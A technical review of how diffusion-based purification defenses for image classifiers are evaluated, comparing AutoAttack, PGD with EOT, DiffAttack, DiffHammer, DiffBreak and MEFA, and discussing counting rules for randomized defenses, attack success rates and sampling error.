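Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to randomized defenses in 2020. They ran APGD once with cross-entropy and once with untargeted DLR, averaging 20 gradients at each step. They dropped FAB because it returns images on or just past the decision boundary, where a small random change can restore the correct label. They also ran Square Attack in their experiments, but did not include it in the released version. It accepted a change only if the margin fell on average over 20 runs, and it was limited to 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000.

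Croce and Hein used the averaging in only three of their nine tests on random defenses. The other six tested three versions of one model, each at two perturbation budgets. Randomness had little influence on that model, so they attacked its simplest version without averaging and reused the adversarial examples on the other two. The three tests with averaging were on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and two of them attacked ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest.

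| Defense | As published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five noisy networks | 51.48% | 48.81% | 49.37% | 45.56% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 52.8% | 30.1% | 31.9% | 26.3% |
| ME-Net alone | 40.8% | 21.5% | 24.3% | 18.2% |

These results improve on the published figures, and Croce and Hein concluded that AutoAttack was also suitable for randomized defenses. But three defenses are a small sample, none was a diffusion purifier, and Tramèr and colleagues later found a stronger attack on ME-Net. Square Attack barely worked on the noisy ensemble, reducing accuracy from 82.39% on clean images to 78.61%.

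### The re-evaluation by Lee and Kim

The DiffPure paper tested its defense with AutoAttack and adjoint gradients, while most other groups treated BPDA as the strongest practical attack on a purifier. In 2023, Lee and Kim examined both choices. They attacked five defenses on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using a WideResNet-28-10 classifier for the diffusion purifiers. Their main attack on the randomized defenses was PGD with EOT, which took 200 steps of size 0.007 and averaged each gradient over 20 runs. They used 512 images for these tests, so the sampling error is around two percentage points.

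| Defense | Earlier gradient | Robust accuracy | New gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38% | Surrogate process | 46.84% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | Surrogate process | 24.06% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.91% | Exact | 33.48% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | Exact | 0.00% |
| SODEF | Adjoint | 57.76% | Exact | 49.28% |

GDMP repeats the noising and denoising cycle four times and guides each denoising step to keep the result similar to the input image. ADP, an older method related to diffusion purifiers, needs at most eight steps, so exact gradients fit in memory. DISCO predicts each pixel's clean color from the features around it. SODEF, the stable neural ODE that lost seven points to a transfer attack on RobustBench, did worse here than its underlying classifier, which has a robust accuracy of 53.69% on its own.

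DISCO and SODEF are deterministic, and the new results for both come from the standard version of AutoAttack. AutoAttack reduced DISCO's accuracy to 0%, so using purification doesn't by itself defeat AutoAttack. The earlier evaluation with BPDA had overstated DISCO's robustness.

Poor gradients can also hide the effect of a design choice. Under BPDA, GDMP's robust accuracy was about 75% whether or not it guided its output toward the input image. Under PGD with EOT, robust accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with the original guidance, and 6.88% with guidance based on structural similarity. Keeping the output close to an adversarial image probably preserves part of the perturbation, but a designer who tested only with BPDA would have missed this drop in robustness. The structural similarity version also had the highest clean accuracy, 93.75%.

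Lee and Kim then compared AutoAttack with PGD. The table also includes two adversarially trained networks with the same architecture, for which PGD used 20 steps. The last row is their own purifier, which runs eight cycles, with little noise in the first cycles and more in the last.

| Defense | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Gowal et al. | 66.01% | 63.38% |
| Adversarial training, Pang et al. | 64.95% | 61.04% |
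| ADP | 33.48% | 59.53% |
| DiffPure | 46.84% | 63.60% |
| Purifier with gradual noise | 55.82% | 70.47% |

AutoAttack was stronger on the adversarially trained networks by three or four points and weaker on the purifiers by 15 to 26, so it ranks the defenses in the wrong order. Its scores put the purifier with gradual noise first of the five and DiffPure second. Both adversarially trained networks beat all three purifiers when each defense is judged by its lower score.

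Approximate gradients can't be the whole reason for AutoAttack's weakness, because the gap appears even on ADP, whose purification process is short enough to compute exact gradients through. The gap also widened as Lee and Kim increased the amount of noise, which suggests that randomness contributes.

When APGD fails on an ordinary classifier, AutoAttack can use its other attacks, but these don't help against purification. Accuracy for the purifier with gradual noise fell only from 90.16% on clean images to 89.38% under Square Attack and 89.18% under FAB. Square Attack needs no gradients, but the scores it relies on are random too.

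Lee and Kim recommend testing diffusion purifiers using PGD with EOT, with gradients from the full process if memory allows and from a surrogate process otherwise. Robust accuracy on their own purifier ranged from 55.82% to 62.73% across six surrogates, so testing only one could have overstated it by almost seven points.

### Does randomness upset APGD's step-size rule?

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with exact gradients for both attacks. The purifier was DiffPure with five DDIM steps, and both attacks averaged each gradient over 20 runs. They tested budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 12 in ℓ1 and 1 in ℓ2.

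| Norm | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack with EOT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 42.2% | 62.70% | 20.5 |
| ℓ1 | 44.3% | 53.91% | 9.6 |
| ℓ2 | 60.8% | 63.87% | 3.1 |

They suggest that the purifier's randomness may disturb the way APGD adjusts its step size, but they don't test this. The idea is plausible, because APGD's rule for halving its step size depends partly on how often the loss rose. On a random defense, the measured loss is noisy, so a good step can look like a bad one.

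Suppose the measured loss at any image varies around its true average with standard deviation $s$, and every step raises the true average by $d$. If the noise is normal, the chance that a step appears to raise the loss is $\Phi\big(d/(\sqrt2\,s)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At its first checkpoint, APGD halves its step size unless the measured loss rose in at least 17 of the 22 steps.

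| True gain per step | Chance of an apparent rise | Expected rises in 22 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.0 |
| 0.25 $s$ | 57% | 12.5 |
| 0.5 $s$ | 64% | 14.0 |
| 1 $s$ | 76% | 16.7 |
| 2 $s$ | 92% | 20.3 |

In the third row, every step raises the true loss, and after 22 steps it has risen by 11 times the noise. APGD would still usually halve the step size. Smaller steps then bring smaller gains while the noise stays the same, so another halving at the next checkpoint is even more likely.

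APGD's other condition for halving the step size depends on the highest loss found so far. A single measurement can be too high by chance, and better pictures found later may then fail to exceed it. The picture that APGD returns to after a halving may also have had a high loss only by chance. Averaging the loss over many runs would reduce all of these errors, but Croce and Hein describe averaging only for the direction of each step. If the rule compares losses from single runs, their noise is 4.5 times as large as that of an average over 20 runs.

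The rule can therefore go wrong in the way Li and colleagues suggest, but this probably isn't the full explanation. The rule is the same for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, yet the difference between the attacks was 20.5 points in ℓ∞ and 3.1 in ℓ2. Even a run that halves its step size at every checkpoint takes 70 of its 100 steps at ε/4 or more, so it is unlikely to fail just because it can't move far enough.

APGD's large first steps may weaken the attack as much as the halving of its step size. An ℓ∞ step moves a value with a weak, noisy gradient as far as any other, so at a step size of 2ε, one wrong sign can move it most of the way across its allowed range. PGD with a step of 0.007 needs nine steps in the same direction to cross that range, so each value depends on many gradients, whose errors partly cancel. Under ℓ2, values with weak gradients move little, which would explain the smaller difference. Running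 APGD with a fixed step of 0.007 would separate these effects, but neither Lee and Kim nor Li and colleagues report this test.

Both studies also ran PGD for more steps, 200 compared with AutoAttack's default of 100 for each of its attacks. This difference is unlikely to explain much, because the attack by Liu and colleagues reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 55.96% with only 20 steps and ten runs per gradient. Their setup was somewhat different, but that result is still well below AutoAttack's figures of about 63%.

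### How DiffAttack works

Kang and colleagues designed DiffAttack specifically for diffusion purifiers. (Chen and colleagues gave the same name to another attack in 2023. Theirs uses a diffusion model to create adversarial pictures, and Li and colleagues include it among their black-box tests.)

An ordinary attack measures its loss only at the classifier, so the gradient has to travel back through the whole purifier. DiffAttack adds a second loss inside the purifier:

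$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_t\big[\alpha(t)\;d(x_t,\,x'_t)\big]$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss. $x_t$ is the picture in the noising stage, $x'_t$ is the picture with the same amount of noise in the denoising stage, and $d$ is the distance between them. The weight $\alpha(t)$ can vary with the noise level. Raising the second loss moves the denoising pictures away from their noising counterparts, so the purifier reconstructs a different picture. The gradient of this loss has a shorter path back to the input, but the changed picture may still get the same label, so the attack also keeps the classification loss. The constant λ balances the two losses.

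The second loss worked best when Kang and colleagues applied it at times spread evenly across the process. They also prove a bound that links the loss to the diffusion model's accuracy. For a given perturbation, the distributions of $x_t$ and $x'_t$ can be far apart only if the model's estimates are inaccurate enough.

DiffAttack computes gradients with a form of checkpointing and averages over several runs. It also keeps attacking images that the classifier has already mislabeled, since one mislabeling may be due to chance.

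On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88%, compared with 70.64% under an attack with adjoint gradients. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reduced robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 classifier from 40.93% to 28.13%. DiffAttack introduced a new loss and improved the gradients at the same time, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the loss. Lee and Kim reached 46.84% on CIFAR-10 with the same type of classifier, using the ordinary loss and a surrogate process. This suggests that most of DiffAttack's advantage over the older attack came from better gradients.

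### Is PGD with EOT always the stronger test?

Newer results mostly support PGD with EOT. Li and colleagues also tried two older optimization attacks with exact gradients, 1,000 iterations and 20 runs per gradient. Under ℓ2, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.8% and 78.3% against these attacks, compared with 60.8% against PGD. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues described BPDA as ineffective against diffusion purifiers, even with EOT. Their own attack, PGDTransfer, is a form of PGD with EOT.

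Some purification papers still use AutoAttack, though. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that PGD with EOT is the more effective test and use it to compare purifiers. To compare their purifiers with adversarial training, they switch to AutoAttack with full gradients, which they say makes the comparison fair. Their method adjusts an image until a model that fills in hidden patches can reconstruct it well. The table shows their most robust version at ε = 8/255 beside the best adversarially trained network in their comparison.

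| Dataset | Purifier, PGD with EOT | Purifier, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.13% | 75.83% | 63.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.91% | 40.13% | 35.65% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 55.90% | 66.12% | 61.85% |

Under AutoAttack, the purifier scores 4 to 12 points higher than adversarial training on all three datasets. If the purifier's score is taken from PGD with EOT instead, it is lower than adversarial training's on all three. Using the same attack on both kinds of defense doesn't make their scores equally close to the true robust accuracy. The purifier's lower score is the tighter upper bound on that accuracy, so these results don't show that the purifier is more robust than adversarial training.

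Dou and colleagues report results for AutoAttack and PGD with EOT on four versions of their purifier across three datasets, and PGD with EOT gave the lower robust accuracy in all 12 cases. On CIFAR-10, the difference was about 14 points for the two versions built on a diffusion model, but only 0.1 and 2.0 points for the two built on a simpler model without diffusion. On SVHN, the simpler versions had differences of 11 and 19 points, so the type of model alone doesn't predict how much weaker AutoAttack will be.

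PGD with EOT also has limits. Liu and colleagues gave an attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would draw, which made the defense deterministic to the attacker. The purifiers then lost most of their robustness. A DDIM purifier, which is random only when it adds the initial noise, lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. A DDPM purifier kept a significant part of its robustness until the attacker also knew the noise added during denoising. The classifier's loss rose steeply along the path of the attack with known noise but only moderately along the path of PGD with EOT.

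Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers remove perturbations poorly and resist attacks mainly because randomness keeps the attacker from finding the most effective direction. This doesn't prove that PGD with EOT misses adversarial examples under the usual threat model, where the attacker knows the system but can't predict its random draws, because the best perturbation for one known draw may do little on the next. But averaging gradients doesn't guarantee the best perturbation across all draws either, and newer attacks such as DiffHammer and DiffBreak change the loss or the way they combine the runs. A figure from PGD with EOT is still only an upper bound on robustness. It also holds only if the attacker can't predict the noise, so a purifier that draws its noise from a known random seed could be far less robust than measured.

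## How should success be counted when a defense is random?

A random defense can label an adversarial image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so each image has a probability of error, $p$. For a deterministic purifier, such as the compression models in *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), $p$ is always 0 or 1, and one run is enough to measure it. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran the diffusion purifier DiffPure ten times on each attacked image, and 46.3% of the images were labeled correctly on some runs and wrongly on others. Whether such an image counts as broken depends on the evaluator's rule.

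### Four rules

Papers on purification use four main rules:

- One fresh run: run the defense once on the finished image and record whether the label is right.
- Average: run it several times and record the share of correct labels.
- Majority vote: run it several times and take the most common label as the answer.
- Worst of N: run it N times and count the image as broken if any run gives a wrong label.

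Suppose a random defense has a 30% chance of misclassifying an image on each run. One fresh run is correct 70% of the time. The chance that ten runs are all correct is $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, so worst of ten counts the image as broken 97% of the time. A vote over 50 runs is correct 99.8% of the time, because it fails only if about half of the runs or more are wrong, and the expected number is 15 out of 50.

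The average error rate alone isn't enough, because it can be the same for defenses that fail in different ways. For example, hypothetical defense A errs on 30% of runs for every image, while hypothetical defense B always errs on 30% of the images and never on the rest.

| Rule | Robust accuracy, defense A | Robust accuracy, defense B |
|---|---|---|
| One fresh run | 70% | 70% |
| Average over ten runs | 70% | 70% |
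| Majority of 50 | 99.8% | 70% |
| Worst of ten | 2.8% | 70% |

A single fresh run and the ten-run average estimate the same quantity, but the average is less noisy. On 500 images, randomness in defense A's runs would typically shift the single-run figure by two points and the ten-run average by 0.6 points.

### Which attacker does each rule describe?

Measuring success on one fresh run suits an attacker who gets a single try, such as someone whose photograph goes through an automatic check once. Averaging success over runs suits that attacker too, as well as a spammer who sends thousands of different images and cares only how many get through.

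Accuracy under a majority vote applies only if the deployed defense purifies each image many times, rather than once, and votes on the results. Purifying more copies takes more computing time. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, measured 5.3 seconds to purify one copy of a CIFAR-10 image on an A100 GPU, 6.5 seconds for ten copies and 26.5 seconds for 128.

Worst of N describes an attacker who can resubmit the same image and needs only one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues give the example of a login system, where one wrong acceptance lets the attacker in. They use ten tries. Kassis and colleagues object that this limit makes sense only if the system blocks people after repeated failures. A spam or phishing filter may keep no record of earlier attempts, so the attacker can continue indefinitely. Even an image with a 1% chance of error on each try then has a 63% chance of getting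 through within 100 tries and a 95% chance within 300.

An evaluator can't estimate this risk from too few runs. Wang, Fu and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of survival over $M$ submissions exists only if the evaluator runs the defense at least $M$ times. With one run, the natural estimate for the image in the example is 100% or 0%, which averages 70%, while the true chance of surviving ten submissions is 2.8%. With $N \ge M$ runs, of which $k$ gave a wrong label, the unbiased estimate is

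$$\binom{N-k}{M}\Big/\binom{N}{M}$$

This is the share of all possible groups of $M$ runs that contain no error. With two errors in 20 runs, it gives a 24% chance of surviving ten submissions.

Worst of N also counts errors that the attack did not cause. In the *DiffHammer* tests, DiffPure labeled unattacked images correctly on 91.0% of runs, but it labeled only 76.6% of the images correctly on all ten runs. The fair baseline for a worst-of-ten score is therefore 76.6%. *DiffBreak* instead compares worst-of-ten robust accuracy with clean accuracy from a single run, which makes the attack look more damaging than it is.

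### Lucky successes during an attack

An attack tests many versions of an image, often at least one per step. If it stops and records a success at the first wrong label, every step gives a random defense another chance to err. Suppose the perturbation has almost no effect, and the defense errs on 3% of runs throughout a 100-step attack. The attack would report success with probability $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%, even though the defense would still label the saved image correctly on 97% of new runs.

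Picking the best step afterward causes the same problem. The *DiffHammer* algorithm tests the image on new runs at every step and reports the lowest robustness it finds. Suppose the defense is right on 70% of runs at each of the 150 steps, and the evaluator uses ten runs per step. Then there is an 80% chance that the measured accuracy will be 30% or less on at least one step.

The remedy is to save the attacked image and run the defense on it again with new random numbers. Luck in choosing the image then no longer affects the estimate. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, made this a separate stage of testing. They save the image from the last step for PGD and the one with the highest loss for APGD.

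It also matters which version of the attacked image is re-tested. Du and colleagues plot the loss during an attack on one image, and it is much lower at the first wrong label than later. An attack that stops at the first wrong label reports too many successes and also produces a weaker adversarial example than it could have found. An evaluator who saves several versions of an image should decide which to use before the re-test, since picking the one that is misclassified most often would again let chance inflate the success count.

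Re-testing takes little time compared with the attack. For one defense in the MEFA study, it took 27 seconds per image, while the full evaluation took 13 minutes. If the evaluator records how many of 50 fresh runs misclassified each image, anyone can later calculate the score under all four rules.

### MEFA

MEFA computes exact gradients through the whole purifier by checkpointing. Du and colleagues used 100 attack steps with 20 runs per gradient on 510 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, then re-tested the saved images with either one run or 50. With 50 runs, they averaged the logits and took the class with the highest average. This is close to a majority vote, but very confident runs count for more.

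They tested two diffusion purifiers (DiffPure and a DDPM version) and a defense built on an energy-based model. Such a model assigns each image an energy, a number that is low for natural-looking images. The defense changes the image in 1,500 small, noisy steps toward lower energy, then classifies the result.

| Defense | Attack | Robust accuracy, 1 run | Robust accuracy, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
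| DiffPure | MEFA with APGD | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack, re-tested | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| DiffPure | BPDA | 80.39% | 86.08% |
| DDPM purifier | MEFA with APGD | 40.20% | 35.29% |
| DDPM purifier | DiffAttack, re-tested | 64.70% | 67.65% |
| Energy-based | MEFA with APGD | 7.84% | 6.08% |
| Energy-based | BPDA | 44.14% | 49.80% |

With PGD instead of APGD, DiffPure's figures are 43.53% and 41.76%. (These labels follow the paper's tables; its text swaps the two attacks.)

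Kang and colleagues originally reported 46.88% for DiffAttack on DiffPure, so the 50-run re-test is 14.7 points higher. About six of those points come from using 50 runs instead of one. The rest could reflect lucky successes in the original count, but the test images and other details also differed. A clean comparison would need the attack-time result on the same 510 images. Du and colleagues report that DiffAttack used the approximate adjoint method for DiffPure, as do Kassis and colleagues. That would help explain why its images did poorly on the re-test.

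Lee and Kim's attack through a surrogate process gave about the same result under both rules, 50.39% with one run and 50.59% with 50 runs. However, this re-test used the shortened purifier, which also lowered clean accuracy.

The energy-based defense drops the most, from 49.80% under BPDA to 6.08% under exact gradients. Both figures are for a version that Du and colleagues retrained with smooth activation functions. Each purification step already follows a gradient, so attacking it requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in the original network. The result is strong evidence that the smooth version isn't robust. It also makes the original's 53.5% under BPDA hard to trust, though it doesn't directly measure the original's robustness.

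The samples are small. The DiffPure difference between one run and 50 comes from 15 of 510 images. On 100 ImageNet images, robust accuracy fell from 24% to 22% with one classifier and rose from 33% to 34% with another. These changes are too small to show a direction. In three trials on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images, the one-run score ranged from 48.3% to 58.3%, and the 50-run score from 55.0% to 58.3%.

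### DiffHammer

DiffHammer changes how an attack combines the gradients from different runs. EOT averages them equally, which works well if one perturbation can fool most runs. But suppose six runs out of ten fail when a patch of the image gets brighter and the other four fail when it gets darker. The two groups' gradients largely cancel, so the average makes slow progress against either group.

Wang, Fu and colleagues therefore aim at the largest group of runs that share a weakness. At each step, the attack does the following:

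1. Purify the image several times and compute the loss and its gradient with respect to each purified image.
2. Estimate which small change would fool the most runs, and give each run a weight according to how likely that change is to fool it.
3. Average the gradients using these weights, so that runs outside the group have little influence.
4. Send the weighted average back through one representative run of the purifier to get a gradient for the original image.

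The last step saves about nine tenths of the time, since the attack backpropagates through the purifier once instead of ten times. It also makes the attack slightly weaker. DiffPure's average robust accuracy was 3.5 points lower when the attack computed separate gradients through every run.

The table gives the results for DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, with ten runs per image.

| Attack | Average over ten runs | Worst of ten |
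|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA | 70.74% | 36.72% |
| PGD with EOT | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

The worst-of-ten rule makes weak attacks look much better. BPDA trails PGD by 18 points on the average but by less than six on the worst of ten, because even a poor perturbation often produces one error in ten runs.

Adding a random defense can also make a robust classifier less robust. By itself, an adversarially trained network had 60.0% robust accuracy under all four rules, because it is deterministic. With DiffPure in front of it, robust accuracy under DiffHammer was 53.7% on average and 35.6% for the worst of ten tries, which is the relevant figure if attackers can resubmit.

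### DiffBreak

Kassis and colleagues argue that DiffHammer's selective weights are unnecessary once the gradients are correct. They found errors in earlier checkpointing code. In one case, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass, which caused an error as large as the gradient at DiffPure's usual noise level. They also found that DiffHammer's code mixed images from a fine sequence of purification steps with gradients for a coarser one.

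They fixed these problems and ran several attacks on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with ten runs per image. The ordinary attack in the table is AutoAttack with exact gradients. GDMP is the guided diffusion purifier from Lee and Kim's tests.

| Attack | DiffPure, worst of ten | DiffPure, vote of ten | GDMP, worst of ten | GDMP, vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
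| Ordinary attack | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

Under a majority vote, neither specialized attack has a clear advantage, and DiffHammer is almost nine points weaker than the ordinary attack on GDMP. Kassis and colleagues treat the differences under the worst-of-ten rule as random variation. That is less convincing for DiffPure, where DiffHammer broke 18 more images than the ordinary attack. DiffHammer looks for a group of runs that it can fool together, which may help it cause at least one error in ten runs without helping it fool more than half of them. An attack should be designed for the rule used to score it.

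The counting rule also matters when the gradients are good. On a smaller classifier, Kassis and colleagues measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 48.05% when they ran the defense once on the final image, and at 30.86% when they ran it 20 times and counted any error as a successful attack. They attribute the second rule to Liu and colleagues. The attack settings differed somewhat between the two tests, but the rule probably accounts for most of the 17-point difference.

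### Does voting help the defender?

*DiffBreak* recommends majority voting as a better defense and as the standard way to evaluate purifiers. In its tests on DiffPure, robust accuracy rose from 35.16% with one run to 39.45% with a vote over ten runs and 47.72% with a vote over 128. For GDMP, it rose from 8.59% to 16.80% and 32.81%. In MEFA's tests with exact gradients under ℓ∞, robust accuracy fell for all three defenses when the number of runs increased from one to 50.

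Voting can do either, depending on how many images lie on each side of an even chance. A large vote is nearly always right if $p$ is below one half and nearly always wrong if it is above (treating all the wrong labels as one). Compared with a single run, it therefore changes robust accuracy over $n$ images by

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{p_i<1/2} p_i\;-\sum_{p_i>1/2}(1-p_i)\right)$$

Voting removes the defender's occasional errors on images it usually gets right, but it also removes the occasional successes on images it usually gets wrong. It therefore helps against a weak attack, which leaves the error rate on most images below one half. A strong attack pushes the error rate on many images well above one half, and voting then turns frequent errors into certain ones.

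MEFA's results mostly follow this pattern. Under ℓ∞ attacks with BPDA, the 50-run rule raised robust accuracy by more than five points for all three defenses, and it also raised it against DiffAttack. Under ℓ∞ attacks with exact gradients, the rule lowered robust accuracy by two to six points. Exact-gradient attacks do less damage under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and there the rule raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65%.

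*DiffBreak* also used a strong ℓ∞ attack but found that voting helped, probably in part because its attacks stop as soon as an image meets the success rule. If the defense errs on an image 35% of the time, it loses a ten-run vote with a probability of 9.5%, so over 100 steps it is almost certain to lose at least once. With a 128-run vote, the chance of losing at least once is only one or two percent. Larger votes would therefore raise robust accuracy even with the same attack and images, because fewer attacks would succeed by chance.

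The one-run figures in *DiffBreak*, 35.16% and 8.59%, are also doubtful. The paper reports the same two numbers elsewhere for the same classifier and purifiers, but for a shorter attack and under the rule that counts any error in 20 runs. Two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. If the numbers were measured under the 20-run rule, the true one-run accuracy is probably higher, which would shrink or eliminate the gain from voting.

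MEFA's comparison is cleaner because it applies both rules to the same saved images with fresh randomness. It suggests that voting does not protect DiffPure against a strong ℓ∞ attack when the attacker has only one try. Voting helps much more when the attacker can resubmit the same image. If each run has a 30% chance of misclassifying an image, the image will get past a single-run defense within ten tries 97% of the time, but will get past a 50-run vote within ten tries only about 2% of the time. Voting also raised DiffPure's clean accuracy in the MEFA tests from 89.0% to 93.3%.

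This protection may not hold if the attacker can make other kinds of changes. Kassis and colleagues designed a low-frequency attack that blends each pixel with its neighbors, using weights learned separately for every pixel. The changes are smooth and spread over many pixels, so the purifier's noise hides them less well. Against a vote of 128, the attack left DiffPure with about 3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GDMP with less than 1%. The attack limits a measure of perceived difference instead of the largest pixel change, so these figures can't be compared with those at 8/255. *TARO* (2026) reports that the same attack reduced another version of DiffPure to 0.0%, while the paper's own purifier kept substantially more of its accuracy.

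## How can attack success rates against purification defenses be compared across papers?

Some purification papers report robust accuracy and others report an attack success rate (ASR). Two ASRs computed from the same test can differ by several points because papers divide by different numbers of images. Converting every ASR to robust accuracy removes that difference, but not the differences between attacks, classifiers and test images.

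### What an attack success rate counts

Let $C$ be the clean accuracy of the whole defense, purifier and classifier together, and $R$ its robust accuracy. Some papers divide by all test images and count every wrong label after the attack. Others divide by the images that the defense labeled correctly before the attack, which leaves out its ordinary mistakes:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}} = 1 - R, \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{correct}} = \frac{C - R}{C} = 1 - \frac{R}{C}$$

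Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure on 510 CIFAR-10 images in their MEFA study. With one run per image, clean accuracy was 89.00% (454 images labeled correctly) and robust accuracy was 45.69% (233 images). The classifier without the purifier labeled 485 images correctly.

| What the paper reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among all images | 277/510 | 54.3% |
| Errors among images the bare classifier got right | 252/485 | 52.0% |
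| Errors among images the full defense got right | 221/454 | 48.7% |
| Drop in accuracy | 89.00 − 45.69 | 43.3 points |

Transfer tests commonly use only images that the classifier labels correctly without the purifier, but this method counts errors that purification causes even without an attack as attack successes. Here, such errors occur on at least 31 of the 485 images (6%).

The figures of 52.0% and 48.7% also assume that no image was misclassified before the attack and classified correctly after it. For AutoAttack this is always true, because the code discards images that are misclassified at the start and counts them as errors. On a random defense the assumption can fail, because some of the initial errors are due to chance. When Du and colleagues averaged 50 runs per clean image, the number of errors fell from 56 to 34, so at least 22 of the 56 images can be classified correctly or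 incorrectly depending on the run. If all 56 were classified correctly after the attack, the attack would have succeeded on 61.0% of the initially correct images instead of 48.7%.

The choice of denominator for the attack success rate (ASR) can change which defense looks better. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, Lee and Kim measured 42.15% robust accuracy for their own purifier and 39.11% for an adversarially trained network. Over all images, the ASRs are 57.9% and 60.9%, so the purifier looks better. Over only the images classified correctly before the attack, they are 40.4% and 38.8%, so the trained network looks better, even though its clean accuracy is lower (63.86% compared with 70.74%). The second rate favors a defense that misclassifies its hardest images before the attack, because those images are not counted. Robust accuracy is therefore the better basis for ranking defenses, while the ASR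 over initially correct images better describes the attack's effect.

Papers also sometimes report robust accuracy as a share of the initially correct images without saying so explicitly. Räber and colleagues report a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a diffusion purifier after 100 iterations of PGD, then give 19.9% after "accounting for" the defense's clean accuracy of 70.7%. The second number is 14.1 divided by 70.7, the share of initially correct images that stayed correct under attack. Only the 14.1% is comparable with robust accuracies in other papers.

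Converting robust accuracy to ASR also requires the clean accuracy from the same test. Du and colleagues quote a DiffAttack result of 54.69% robust accuracy on a DDPM purifier and list its clean accuracy as 100%, but Kang and colleagues, who designed DiffAttack, give 87.50%. The ASR over initially correct images is 37.5% with the correct clean accuracy of 87.50%, but 45.3% with the incorrect 100%. Mixing counting rules causes similar but smaller errors. In the worked case, combining the one-run robust accuracy with the 50-run clean accuracy of 93.33% would give an ASR of 51.0% instead of 48.7%.

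No formula converts between targeted and untargeted success rates. In the worked case, an untargeted ASR over all images starts at 11% before any attack, while a targeted ASR would start at about 1% if the ordinary errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. A targeted ASR is a lower bound on the untargeted ASR for the same attacked images, since every image classified as the target class is also misclassified. AutoAttack's results are all untargeted, even those from its targeted attacks, because it counts any misclassification as a success.

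### Sampling error and shared images

Attacks on diffusion purifiers take so much computation that most papers test only a few hundred images. If a test on $n$ randomly chosen images gives a robust accuracy of $p$, the 95% margin of error for the full test set is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

| Images | Margin of error near 46% |
|---|---|
| 60 | ±12.6 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 256 | ±6.1 points |
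| 512 | ±4.3 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

When two papers each test their own sample of 512 images, the difference between their attack success rates includes sampling error from both, and its margin of error is ±6.1 points. Many of the improvements that purification papers report are smaller than that.

The "±" values in these papers usually measure variation between repeated runs, not the uncertainty from testing on a limited set of images. Lee and Kim give DiffPure's robust accuracy as 46.84 ± 1.44%, where 1.44 is the standard deviation over five repetitions on the same 512 images. This reflects randomness in the attack and the defense, but it would be just as small if those images happened to be unusually easy. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests defenses for AI agents that look at web pages, reports intervals that fit its sample sizes. With JPEG compression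 as the defense, accuracy on 60 pages was 40.0% (interval 28.3% to 51.7%). An attack adapted to the defense lowered it to 8.3% (1.7% to 16.7%), so the drop is clear even in a small sample. For a diffusion purifier tested on 20 pages, accuracy fell from 45.0% to 30.0%, but the intervals overlap widely.

Readers can sometimes infer how many images a test used from its reported percentages. Du and colleagues list a re-test of the adjoint attack as using 100 images, with a robust accuracy of 88.33%, but accuracy on 100 images must be a whole-number percentage. The figure fits 53 out of 60, and the other percentages in that row also fit 60 images.

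Kang and colleagues say they tested DiffAttack on 512 images and averaged over three random seeds. Yet all six robust accuracies they report for it against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 are multiples of 1/64 (46.88% is 30/64, for example). With 512 images, only about one result in eight would be such a multiple by chance. The results may therefore come from 64 images, which would raise the margin of error to about ±12 points.

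Testing the same images in both papers allows a much finer comparison, because an image that both attacks break, or that neither breaks, tells nothing about which attack is stronger. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the new attack breaks and $c$ the number that only the old one breaks. The difference in robust accuracy and its margin are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

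Suppose two attacks are tested on the same 512 images, and the new one succeeds on 26 where the old one failed and fails on 6 where the old one succeeded. The new attack's success rate is 3.9 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of ±2.1, so it is very probably stronger. If each attack were tested on a different set of 512 images, the same difference would be well within the margin of error.

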